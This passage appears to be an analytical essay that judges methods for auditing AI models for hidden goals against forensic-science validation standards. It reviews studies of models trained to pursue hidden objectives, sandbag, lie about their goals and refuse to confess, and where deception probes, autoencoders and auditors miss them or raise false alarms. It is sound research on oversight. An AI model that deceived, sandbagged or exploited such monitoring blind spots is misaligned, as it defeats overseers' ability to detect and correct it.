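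The negative result looks impressive, but most of the confidence was there before the test. The probability that the model has no hidden goal was 98 percent and rises to 99.6 percent. Changing the starting probability and the miss rate, with the false positive rate still at 5 percent, shows how much the negative result contributes:

| Probability of a hidden goal before the test | After a negative result, if the detector misses 20% | If it misses 50% | If it misses 90% |
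|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 5.0% | 11.6% | 19.1% |
| 50% | 17.4% | 34.5% | 48.6% |

In the top row, the auditor can report a probability below 2 percent even with a detector that misses nine hidden goals out of ten, although the test has contributed almost nothing. At a miss rate of 95 percent, the test would contribute nothing, because the detector would flag 5 percent of models whether or not they had a hidden goal.

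The bottom row is more worrying because someone who starts with a 50 percent probability of a hidden goal should still put it at 17 percent after a negative result from the better detector. A negative result therefore gives the least reassurance to the people who are most worried. Nobody has measured how common hidden goals are in real models, so an auditor can't justify choosing one starting probability for everyone. It would be more useful to report the likelihood ratio and show the resulting probability for several starting probabilities.

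Auditors who follow up only the flagged models can learn how many flags are false alarms but not the miss rate, because the four missed models are among the 935 that nobody investigated. The FDA makes a similar point about studies in which researchers recheck only the cases where two tests disagree. Both tests may be wrong where they agree, so researchers also need to check some of those cases against the best available standard.

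### Counting models, not prompts

Suppose auditors send 1,000 prompts to each of ten known-answer models, and a probe detects the hidden goal every time. The auditors have tested only ten hidden goals, so the probe could still miss up to 26 percent of models with such goals. The upper bound on the miss rate would be 0.03 percent if the 10,000 prompts were independent tests. They are not independent, because all the prompts to one model run through the same weights, and a probe that can detect the goal on one prompt can probably detect it on the next.

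When medical researchers take several samples from one patient, the results are interdependent. The FDA's formulas assume one sample per patient, and the agency advises researchers who take more to consult its statisticians. Some firearms studies have the same problem. Examiners can make 45 comparisons among ten bullets, but those comparisons are interdependent because they reuse the same bullets. Monson and colleagues faced a related problem, since a few examiners made most of the errors in their study. They used a statistical model that allows each examiner to have a different error rate.

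A standard approximation shows how quickly the apparent sample size can shrink:

effective number of tests ≈ *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *N* is the total number of prompts, *m* is the number per model, and ρ measures how alike the results from one model are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 10,000 prompts spread evenly over ten models, a ρ of 1 leaves ten effective tests, and a ρ of 0.1 leaves about 99. Ten models may provide fewer than ten effective tests if researchers made them all from the same base model with the same training recipe.

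Prompts are the right unit for some claims. Testing a probe on thousands of varied prompts to one model gives good evidence of how often it catches that model's deceptive replies, but weak evidence that it would work on the next model.

A probe's false-alarm rate can be much higher for a whole model than for a single reply. Suppose a probe wrongly flags one honest reply in 1,000, and the auditor raises an alarm if any of a model's 1,000 replies is flagged. If the errors are independent, 63 percent of honest models will set off an alarm. An auditor who used the 0.1 percent rate for whole models would make a positive result look far stronger than it is.

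The number of known-answer models that auditors need depends on how probable they thought a hidden goal was before the test. Suppose they want a negative result to bring that probability below 1 percent, and the detector's false positive rate for whole models is 5 percent. If they started at 2 percent, they can tolerate a miss rate of up to 47 percent, and catching five out of five independent known-answer models would support that at the 95 percent confidence level. If they started at 20 percent, the miss rate can't exceed 3.8 percent, and they would need to test 77 models without a miss, or 311 if they started at 50 percent.

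## How interpretability methods do when the right answer is known

The closest equivalent to a black-box study in interpretability is an audit in which the people who trained the model know the right answer and the auditors do not. Anthropic ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025, with four teams auditing one model. Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it believed would score highly with its reward model, a program that grades a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

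*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, and between them they used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and data searches. The fourth team, which did not find the objective, could only send the model messages.

The successful teams also had the training data, so interpretability may not explain the difference. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) recounts how researchers at Anthropic later repeated the exercise with automated auditors. The auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on data that included the invented documents, and failed with one trained on data that did not. The autoencoder may therefore have been little more than a way to search for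 incriminating text.

The experiment showed that auditors can find a hidden objective, but one model is too few to estimate how often they would. It also couldn't measure false alarms, because it included no model without a hidden objective.

### Three harmless models among five

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that also included harmless models. The UK AI Security Institute ran it with Anthropic and FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. One group built three harmless models and two that sandbagged, meaning that they deliberately did worse on some tests than they could. A second group of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models.

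The auditors judged only one of the five models correctly. They put the chance of sandbagging above 90 percent for each of the three harmless models, and wrote that they would deploy only Cedar, a model that was sandbagging on most of its tests. They probably overstated their confidence, because the rules required at least 90 percent confidence for a winning answer.

Methods that use outputs alone caused most of the errors. The auditors looked for prompts that raised a model's scores, expecting sandbagging models to improve more than harmless ones, but harmless models often improved as much. A deception probe did better. It gave Cedar high scores across many tests, more consistently than any other model, but the auditors did not trust the probe enough to rely on it.

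The auditors' distrust of the probe was reasonable. Double negatives in a harmless model's answers also set it off. Another harmless model looked deceptive only because the auditors had compared its scores with too small a set of ordinary conversations. If they had known the probe's false positive rate, they could have decided how much weight to give its results.

In a second round, the auditors could also train the models. Training on a single worked example was enough to bring out a sandbagger's full performance, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, and the auditors ended with two correct verdicts out of five. In an earlier game with five simpler models, they had caught one of two sandbaggers and flagged no harmless models. Across the two games, they wrongly flagged three of six harmless models. This is not a usable false positive rate, because the builders had designed the three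 harmless models in the final game to look suspicious. Taylor and colleagues declined to estimate error rates from ten models and one team of auditors.

### AuditBench

AuditBench is much larger. Sheshadri and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, made 56 models from the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations and a hidden preference for Russia's interests, in four models. They trained each model on either examples of the behaviour or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to teach it not to confess.

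An automated auditor investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The auditor succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary chat alone, and between 51.6 and 58.0 percent of the time with the three best tools. Like chat, those tools used only the model's outputs, but they had a second model write many varied prompts.

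No interpretability tool did as well. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model. Steering the models towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3 percent, partly because the steered models reported faults they did not have, which the auditor then pursued.

Sparse autoencoders had their best result on a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The auditor identified the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, but in 15 of 16 with each of two output-only tools. The model was also one of the 12 on which the researchers had developed their tools.

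AuditBench provides no false positive rate because every model had a planted behaviour and the auditor always had to name ten candidates, so it could never correctly report finding nothing. False alarms might be common if auditors relied on models' own statements. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B about four of the planted behaviours. It had been taught none of them, but 17.5 to 20 percent of its answers were false confessions.

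An interpretability tool can also seem useful only because it leads the auditor to ask better questions. *Pando* (2026), another benchmark of known-answer models, controls for this by giving the output-only method the same budget and record of questions and answers. When the models explained their decisions truthfully, prompting matched or beat every interpretability method. That is the easiest case for prompting, but auditors want internal evidence mainly for models that give no explanation or a false one.

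### Tools that describe activity in words

Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reported that the oracles matched or beat the best earlier interpretability methods on auditing benchmarks. They were also among the better interpretability tools in AuditBench.

Activation oracles often give wrong answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tested four oracles on questions whose answers were available only in the activations. The oracles were right 17 to 65 percent of the time and gave no reliable indication of which answers to trust. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists invented details and vagueness among the main problems. The paper's changes to the training made the oracles much more pleasant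 to use but only marginally more capable.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, introduced in May 2026, learn to describe activations without examples of correct descriptions. One model turns activations into a short text, and a second model tries to rebuild the activations from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which favors texts that contain useful information but doesn't directly require each statement to be true.

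Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave this tool to an automated auditor to investigate the model from the 2025 experiment. The auditor could identify the hidden objective without the training data, which it could not reliably do with earlier tools. According to the technology site Noqta, auditors with the tool identified hidden motives in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, compared with under 3 percent for the alternatives. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable improvement. When the auditor could search the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, the search alone worked well and the new tool added nothing.

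An improvement from 3 to 15 percent is valuable to an auditor looking for leads but little use for clearing a model, because the auditor would still miss the objective at least 85 percent of the time. The researchers also read the activations at a layer where earlier work had already found signs of the objective, an advantage that an auditor of an unfamiliar model would lack. At a later layer, the tool's output mentioned some of the model's odd preferences but not their connection to reward models.

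These tools do get information from the activations. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on twelve models that researchers had trained to conceal a secret word. The tools had learned only from the original models, before that training, but still named the word at 14 to 27 percent of the positions in the text. They could not have copied it from the prompt, because models with different secrets received identical prompts that contained none of the secret words.

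It is harder to tell whether a particular description is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a monitoring model could pick out the true description of some activations from alternatives. When the alternatives described other activations, the monitor picked the true description in all 320 comparisons. When they were fluent copies with one, two or four false claims, it did so in only 56 to 64 percent, where guessing would give 50. A reader can therefore be confident that a description belongs to the right conversation but have little idea whether its details, which auditors would usually rely on, are correct.

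*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), also from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, reports newer tests on one small open model, Qwen3-8B. The model judged an author's age or native language, or the period of a book, and was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text. That suggests the descriptions contained knowledge that the model could not report directly. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone. An auditor with a strong model may learn more by having it read the transcript than by examining the weaker model's activations.

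Another of their tests resembles a common task in audits, working out why a model made a mistake. The researchers gave Qwen 30 questions with the right answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. If Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and asked again to see whether the mark had misled it. They then tested whether a judge could identify the cause of the mistake from the descriptions. None of their improvements to the tool raised the score on this task.

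Longer training could make the tool worse. All the scores rose at first, but later the descriptions became less informative about how Qwen had solved a mathematics problem and when a book had been written, even though the reconstructions were still improving. Developers therefore cannot just measure reconstruction accuracy instead of testing whether the tool helps an auditor.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closest to measuring false positives on ordinary use. They used the descriptions to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested, and flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts. Both were conversations about designing tests, so the topic probably triggered the flag. With only 50 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 12 percent. The tool also missed cases. In one test, it flagged fewer transcripts than the researchers found by reading what the model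 had openly written, partly because it examined only 50 words or word fragments from each long response.

### Deception probes

Researchers have published more error rates for probes than for the other methods. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a probe that caught at least 96 percent of deceptive answers while flagging 1 percent of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the work and found that the code, unlike the paper, set the threshold for flagging an answer using scores for single words or word fragments instead of whole answers. Correcting the threshold lowered the detection rate to 73.2 percent.

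The probe did worse on unfamiliar material. *Liars' Bench* (2025), by Kretschmar and colleagues, tests detectors on models that lie because of a prompt or their training. Cooney and colleagues report that the probe and an output-based detector did little better than guessing in many of the benchmark's settings.

Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 known-answer models of their own, based on two closely related Qwen models. One of them treats the user as a woman, for example by choosing feminine word endings in French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. For comparison, the researchers also asked about topics on which the models would not be expected to lie.

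The scores here are balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. The earlier probe scored 0.85 when prompts told ordinary models to lie, but 0.52 on the models trained to lie. A new probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A detector based only on the model's answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions fell from 0.85 to 0.50.

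The earlier probe failed partly because the researchers had calibrated its threshold on ordinary chat, and it did not suit the new models. The probe still scored a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer about 75 percent of the time. An auditor who sets a threshold on one kind of text and uses it on another may have the same calibration problem without knowing it.

A language model that read the trained models' visible reasoning scored 0.82, well above both probes. The comparison favours the language model because the researchers kept only training examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. It would presumably do much worse on a model that does not write down its reasoning.

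In October 2026 FAR.AI reported far better results for detecting hidden goals. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained larger probes on 163,016 transcripts, using activations from several layers of the model at once. In one test, two models denied having the same goal, and only one of them was lying. The researchers removed the reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure and a monitor that read only the transcripts could not tell the lies from the honest denials. The best probe caught 94 percent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the honest denials.

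These rates give a likelihood ratio of about 31 for a positive result, which would be strong evidence in most audits. But they were measured on answers from two models, so they don't establish how often the probe would succeed on a new model. The auditor also has to ask about the right goal, which nobody knows in a real audit.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) explains why results vary so much. The study found that different kinds of deception call for different probes, and that simple probes can also flag honest answers. The instructions used to produce the training examples accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in performance. An auditor can choose a suitable probe for a known kind of deception, but not one for ruling out deception in general.

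### How the studies compare with PCAST's criteria

The table applies PCAST's six criteria for a validation study to the main studies of each method.

| Criterion | Whole audits | Tools that describe activity | Deception probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many realistic samples | Partly: AuditBench has 56 models, but they share one base model and only 14 behaviours. | No: the main audit test used a single model with a planted objective. | Partly: Cooney and colleagues used 13 trained models, but based them on two similar ones. | 
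| Blinding | Mostly: auditors did not know the answers, though AuditBench's auditor knew that there was something to find. | Partly: the automated auditor did not know the objective, but the researchers used earlier findings to choose the layer. | Mostly: Cooney and colleagues tuned their probes on separate data, so the test answers could not influence the settings. |
| Design fixed in advance | Partly: Taylor and colleagues set the rules for winning beforehand, but AuditBench's results include models used to develop the tools. | Partly: Fraser-Taliente and colleagues adjusted the grading rules on 22 reports, then froze them. | Partly: Hollinsworth and colleagues made a question more specific on one benchmark because of false positives. |
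| No stake in the outcome | Partly: a government institute led the sandbagging experiment, but Anthropic's researchers helped to create AuditBench. | No: Anthropic developed natural language autoencoders and ran their main audit test. | Partly: the UK institute tested another group's probe, but also one of its own. |
| Open data | Mostly: both larger audit studies released their models, but Anthropic did not release the weights of its 2025 model. | Partly: Anthropic released code and tools for open models, but not the weights of the model it audited. | Yes: both main studies released their data, and open code exposed the earlier threshold error. |
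| Agreement between groups | No: interpretability seemed to help in one experiment and mostly trailed output-only tools in another. | No: the tools help on some planted behaviours but not on the natural ones tested so far. | No: results on hidden goals range from near guessing to 94 percent detection. |

Interpretability researchers do well on openness by forensic standards. Cooney and colleagues, for example, could find an error in another group's probe by running its code. Researchers do worst on the last row of the table. The probes improved greatly between June and October 2026, but PCAST considered a single good result from the team that built a method insufficient evidence for firearms analysis.

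Some of these methods have failed tests, while others have never been given the relevant test. Two studies fairly tested whether sparse autoencoders help automated auditors, and neither found a reliable improvement, so an auditor has evidence against using them for that purpose. The three audit experiments give no usable false positive rate for ordinary models, so that rate could be high or low. PCAST found the same difference between bitemark comparison, which had done badly in tests, and footwear comparison, which nobody had tested.

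### Planted and naturally occurring behaviour

Fingerprint researchers can make a study realistic by using smudged and partial prints, but interpretability researchers have no equivalent supply of models known to have developed a hidden goal by accident. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the proposed workarounds are useful but not sufficient. Researchers therefore plant the behaviour, and the accuracy they measure may depend on how they planted it.

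AuditBench provides the clearest evidence that success depends on how the test models were trained. For the same 14 behaviours, averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on models that had learned a behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, compared with 22.2 percent on models that had learned from examples and had the stronger training. Interpretability tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group, but lowered it by more than three percentage points on both groups with the stronger training. Testing only the easiest group would therefore have made the tools look helpful.

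*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar dependence in 163 models with planted biases. The more often a model put its bias into words, the more often an auditor using only outputs found it, with a correlation of 0.79. No single factor predicted the results for a tool that examines a model's internals. The tool revealed less about gender-biased models that had kept more of the original model's chat quality, and more about racially biased models that were more accurate in their own field.

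Planted behaviours are probably too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research showing that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's activity. A goal that developed gradually during ordinary training might be spread more widely. Taylor and colleagues similarly warn that their sandbagging models' full performance may have been easier to restore than that of a model with its own reason to underperform.

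Other features make planted behaviours harder to find. AuditBench trained its models specifically not to confess, which ordinary training might never do. Taylor and colleagues trained the underperformance directly into their models, so the models could underperform without reasoning about it in writing. A model that came to sandbag by itself might reveal its plan in its visible reasoning, or it might adapt to the auditors' methods and be harder to catch.

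A planted behaviour may also lack the mental state that a probe is supposed to detect. If researchers train a model to say that the sky is green, it might still believe that the sky is blue, in which case it is lying. But it might also have come to believe that the sky is green, or say it by reflex. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of open known-answer models and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. A probe that finds no lie in such a model may be right, even though the study would count this as a miss.

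Some models may not show their planted behaviour reliably. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 smaller AuditBench models, using criteria fixed in advance. A model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the untrained model did. Only seven passed. The test used different prompts from AuditBench's own checks, so it does not prove that the other six were failures. But if an auditor found nothing in them, unreliable behaviour could be part of the reason.

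Cooney and colleagues tried to establish what their models believed by checking the models' written reasoning and then testing them in new situations. Models of one type acted on the planted belief about the user's gender in 78 percent of the new cases, and models of the other type did so in 60 percent. This is better evidence of belief than most earlier studies had, but the method biases the test by excluding the lies that are hardest to detect, because researchers can only confirm that a model is lying if they have some way of detecting the lie.

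In one comparison, researchers prompted an ordinary model to conceal what it knew about the user's gender, and the "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85. The probe did much worse on models trained to conceal the same thing, so training made this kind of lie harder for it to detect. But this doesn't show that a naturally occurring lie would be harder still, because it might differ from both the prompted and the trained lies.

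*Would this change your answer?* (2026) gives the most direct evidence about behaviour that nobody planted. It tests whether tools that examine a model's internals help predict how changing a prompt will alter its behaviour. On two models, none of three tools improved on predictions made from the transcript alone. Having Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool did not help. The same kinds of tools had clearly helped find behaviours planted by narrow training.

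The contrast could be because planted behaviours are too easy to find, but the two tests also involved different tasks. Finding a planted behaviour means working out what a model tends to do, whereas the test on natural behaviour required predicting what the model would have done after a particular change. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what would have happened after such a change. When a change to the prompt did alter the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly named the cause in only 0.6 percent of cases. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to ask the same question about planted and natural behaviours.

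The effect of model size is also unknown. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, Cooney and colleagues found that detectors did better on more capable models when prompts told the models to lie. They did not test whether this also holds for models trained to lie, and all 13 of their trained models had 27 billion parameters.

Some faults that nobody planted also have known causes, although most of the known cases are less worrying than a hidden goal. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to prompts written in English. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had become fixed on the idea that the user's first language was not English. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies were still in the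 original language. The researchers could confirm this explanation without relying on the autoencoder.

It is one success that Anthropic chose to publish, so it gives no detection rate. Developers could measure one with models whose odd behaviour they have already traced to its cause through the training data. They could give these models to auditors who have only the internal tools, and publish how often the auditors find the same cause. There is no reason to expect a model to hide a fault of this kind, so the rate would probably overstate how often auditors would find a goal that a model is trying to conceal.

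## Validity as applied: bias, documentation and overstatement

Even a well-measured detection rate is relevant to a particular audit only if the auditors use the method properly, on material like that in the study, and don't exaggerate what they found. PCAST called this *validity as applied*. Foundational validity means only that a method can be reliable in principle, whereas validity as applied means that a particular expert used it reliably in a particular case. DNA analysis has foundational validity, for example, but contaminated swabs still misled the German police.

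PCAST's requirements come down to four:

- Tests must have measured how often this examiner gets the right answer, because examiners who use the same method differ considerably in accuracy.
- The examiner must make the procedures, results and laboratory notes available, so that other scientists can check the work.
- The evidence must resemble the samples in the validation studies.
- The examiner must report the method's false positive rate and sensitivity, and claim nothing stronger than the data support.

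The National Academies' guide tells judges to consider an expert's qualifications separately from whether the expert applied the method reliably in the case at hand. Even a proficient expert has to show reliable application through documentation.

Much of the skill in using a probe is in setting it up. An auditor could set the threshold wrongly even if the probe had passed every validation study. The developers of one deception probe made this mistake with their threshold, which Cooney and colleagues later corrected.

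### Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint

After the bombing of commuter trains in Madrid on 11 March 2004, Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators. On 19 March the FBI Laboratory identified it as Brandon Mayfield's, a lawyer in Oregon, and the examiner expressed "100 percent certainty". The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance. The Spanish police could not confirm the match and reported a negative result on 13 April, but the FBI stood by its conclusion and arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. Mayfield went free the next day, and the FBI apologised.

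The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) lists six main causes of the error. One is that the two men's prints were unusually similar. Any database search carries this danger, because searching millions of prints returns the closest lookalikes whether or not the right person is in the database.

Another cause was bias from Mayfield's own prints. The first examiner had marked seven points in the Madrid print before seeing Mayfield's, and then reinterpreted five of them to fit. After finding about ten similar points, the FBI's examiners began to see features that Mayfield's print had led them to expect but that were not in the Madrid print. They also relied on extremely small details and explained away differences between the prints.

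This is *confirmation bias*, the tendency to interpret evidence to fit what one already believes. A second examiner should have caught the error, but knew the first examiner's conclusion and confirmed it.

*Contextual bias* is the influence of background information that has no bearing on the comparison. Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. The FBI learned this while investigating him after the match, so it does not explain the original mistake. But Fox News reported that the Inspector General concluded his religion had probably made the examiners less willing to reconsider the match.

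The psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues used the Mayfield case in a 2006 experiment. They gave five examiners pairs of prints that the examiners themselves had judged to match five years earlier. They led the examiners to believe that the prints came from that case, but told them to ignore this. Four of the five no longer called the prints a match. Five people are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the experiment shows that context can also make an examiner more likely to miss a true match.

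### Revising the features to fit

FBI scientists and their collaborators later measured how often examiners revise their markings. In *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners’ markup between Analysis and Comparison*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2014) gave each of 170 examiners 22 pairs of prints. Their software first showed only the crime-scene print and recorded the features the examiner marked. It then showed the known print and recorded every change.

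In 90.3 percent of identifications, the examiner had added or deleted features after seeing the known print. Every examiner made some revisions. Examiners judged some crime-scene prints good enough only to exclude people. When they then compared one of these with a print from the same finger, they identified it 26 percent of the time. In the study's one false identification, the examiner had added almost all of the matching features during the comparison.

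A revision may be correct, since a second look takes more time and may reveal real detail. Examiners who did not make an identification added features more often when the prints came from the same source. But examiners can also reach a false match by the same process, and they may not notice the difference.

PCAST also highlighted the same group's finding that the number of features examiners marked jumped at the threshold for an identification, which was about seven features for most examiners but 12 for those who followed a 12-point standard. The researchers suspected that some examiners decide early and then mark features to support the decision. British examiners, who once needed 16 points, reportedly used the known print to "tease the points out" after they were convinced of a match.

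Auditors work in this direction when they start from a model's bad behaviour and look through its active features for an explanation, as Anthropic's researchers did with Claude Mythos Preview's reckless episodes. This is a sensible way to form a hypothesis, but it confirms one poorly. If 300 features are active in a passage and one label in 100 sounds sinister, an auditor will find about three sinister labels even when the passage is innocent.

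Feature labels can be biased. Suppose a feature is active in passages about surprise parties, sealed court records and doctors who withhold a diagnosis. Someone could reasonably label it "discretion", "secrecy" or "concealment". A person who already suspects the model of hiding something will probably choose "concealment", and the executive who later reads the audit report will see only that label.

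### Searches that nobody reports

An auditor who uses a probe also has to choose a layer, a threshold, a set of training examples and a way to combine scores. Suppose each combination has a 5 percent chance of flagging an honest model. If an auditor tries *k* combinations and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them flags the model is

1 − 0.95^*k*

which is 64 percent for 20 combinations. A report that describes only the successful combination will make a likely accident look like a one-in-twenty event.

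Selective reporting is more dangerous when an auditor wants to clear a model. Suppose a team has five probes that each detect 80 percent of hidden goals, and it reports that the model is clean if any probe finds nothing. The team will then catch a hidden goal only if all five probes detect it, which happens 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵) if their misses are independent. Real probes read the same activations and tend to miss the same things, so the detection rate would fall by less, but a reader who sees only the reported probe's 80 percent detection rate cannot correct for the drop.

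This can happen without dishonesty, because a researcher may sincerely believe that the noisy probe was badly calibrated and the quiet one was not. Lan and colleagues write that small choices about metrics can produce very different explanations of a network that look equally plausible, and that switching from one common measure to another can change which components appear to matter most. They list cherry-picking among the field's known pitfalls and recommend testing on random or complete samples and reporting the negative cases.

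Errors in the code can also produce a conclusion without being visible in the reported numbers. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested whether safety benchmarks respond properly to edits to their questions, and documented several such errors in their own work. On two of the five benchmarks, some formatting edits never reached the program that scored the model, so the model would have seemed perfectly stable under edits it had not received. While fixing this, they introduced another bug that again made real effects look like zero.

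Their study covers benchmarks and two small models, so it gives no error rate for interpretability work. But a probe attached to the wrong layer could fail in the same way, giving low scores that look like those of an honest model. An auditor can guard against this by running a few transcripts known to score high through the same code. If they score low, the setup is faulty.

### Records and blind checks

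PCAST wanted every laboratory to adopt a rule the FBI introduced after the Mayfield error. Examiners must finish and document their analysis of the crime-scene print before they look at any known print, and must separately record anything they add or change later. In Ulery and colleagues' experiment, the software enforced this order, and examiners still revised their marks in nine out of ten identifications. The rule therefore lets a reviewer see how much of a match depends on features the examiner found only after seeing the suspect's print, though it doesn't prevent such revisions.

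An auditor could follow the same rule by recording the features, labels, layer, threshold and the result that would count as a warning before opening the transcripts in question. The auditor would record any later changes in a separate log, with the reason for each. The log should also list every probe and setting the team tried, including those that found nothing.

Lan and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Martian, have proposed a broader system for interpretability research. Researchers would post replications, criticisms and failed experiments on a shared platform, where others could comment on them at any time. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines. The system would also trace each claim to the assumptions, experiments and other claims it depends on, so that readers could see which claims lose support if an experiment turns out to be wrong.

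That tracing would be the most useful part for a safety audit, because it resembles the case notes that PCAST wanted examiners to hand over. The open platform would be harder to adapt, since developers rarely let outsiders examine the internals of their best models. The proposal is also untested, and Lan and colleagues say nobody should trust such a system until people have tried and refined it. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

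Blind verification is meant to prevent the mistake the second examiner made in the Mayfield case. In the cases it considers riskiest, such as those that depend on a single fingerprint, the FBI now has a second examiner repeat the work without knowing the first one's conclusion. In many other laboratories, second examiners check only identifications, so when they receive a print they can guess that the first examiner made one. PCAST recommended having second examiners check a mixture of conclusions, but it knew of no laboratory that did so.

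The benefit of a second examiner's check is easy to overestimate. The Justice Department suggested multiplying the two examiners' error rates, which would turn one error in 600 into one in 360,000. PCAST objected that both examiners may go wrong on the same difficult print. In the Miami-Dade study, second examiners checked 15 of the 42 false identifications and repeated none. This is encouraging, but 15 cases are too few to rule out second examiners repeating as many as 18 percent of such errors.

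When a language model writes the labels, blinding should be easier in interpretability than in fingerprint examination, where an examiner can't easily forget a case. The auditor can start a new session, leave out any mention of the suspected behaviour, and mix the feature in question with a hundred others. But the same model will tend to repeat its mistakes across sessions, so agreement between two sessions adds little. A label from a different model or a person would be a better check.

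### Testing the people who do the work

PCAST considered regular proficiency tests the only scientific way to show that a particular examiner can apply a subjective method. It also thought the existing tests were inadequate, because they were unpublished and laboratories favoured easy ones. Results from volunteers can also overstate examiners' ability, since better examiners are more likely to take part.

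People also perform differently when they know they are being tested. PCAST therefore wanted laboratories to hide test cases in ordinary work, much as the US airport security agency sends bags containing weapons through its own checkpoints. By 2016 the Houston Forensic Science Center was doing this with its firearms examiners and chemistry unit. PCAST thought it was too early to require hidden tests everywhere, but expected large laboratories to use them widely within five years.

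The same approach could work for AI audits. Someone outside the audit team could train a hidden goal into one copy of a model awaiting release, give another copy harmless extra training, and send both to the team as ordinary candidates. Without the harmless copy, the team could learn to recognise signs of extra training. The results would show how well these auditors do with their own tools, on this model and under their usual deadlines. In published exercises such as the sandbagging game, by contrast, the auditors knew they were taking part in a test. A planted goal may be easier to find than one that arose by accident, so failing the hidden test would be more informative than passing it.

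An outside body should run these tests, because a developer that audits its own model has a stake in the result. PCAST noted that nearly all American crime laboratories have close ties to the prosecution, and worried about subtle bias even among honest staff. Such bias may make a laboratory too ready to declare a match. At an AI company, the pressure is mostly to find nothing, because a finding could delay a release. Interpretability researchers may also hope for a striking discovery, which would bias them towards warning findings. Hidden tests with both kinds of copy could detect either bias.

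### What hair examiners told juries

An examiner can follow a method perfectly and still exaggerate the result in court. PCAST described testimony in which examiners claimed a "zero" error rate, or said that a bullet came from one gun "to the exclusion of every other firearm in the world".

Many of these exaggerations turn a class claim into an individual one. Class characteristics are features that many objects share, such as the design features of a gun model. They can narrow the list of possible sources, and a difference in them can rule a source out. An individual claim identifies one source, such as the gun that fired a bullet or the person a hair came from. It needs evidence that the method can distinguish that source from others in the same class.

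In 2012 the Justice Department and the FBI began to review old testimony about microscopic hair comparison, which the FBI had used in about 3,000 cases. DNA tests had recently exonerated three people whose cases included overstated testimony from FBI hair examiners. The agencies worked with the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). The four organizations first agreed on what the science could support, then compared the transcripts with that standard.

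By March 2015 the FBI had reviewed about 500 cases, including 268 in which an examiner gave testimony against the defendant at trial. In 257 of those, or 96 percent, the examiner made erroneous statements to the jury, according to NACDL's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project*. At least 35 of the defendants had received a death sentence, and the reviewers found errors in 33 of their cases. The problem went far beyond a few careless examiners, since 26 of 28 had made erroneous statements in testimony or reports, according to NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015).

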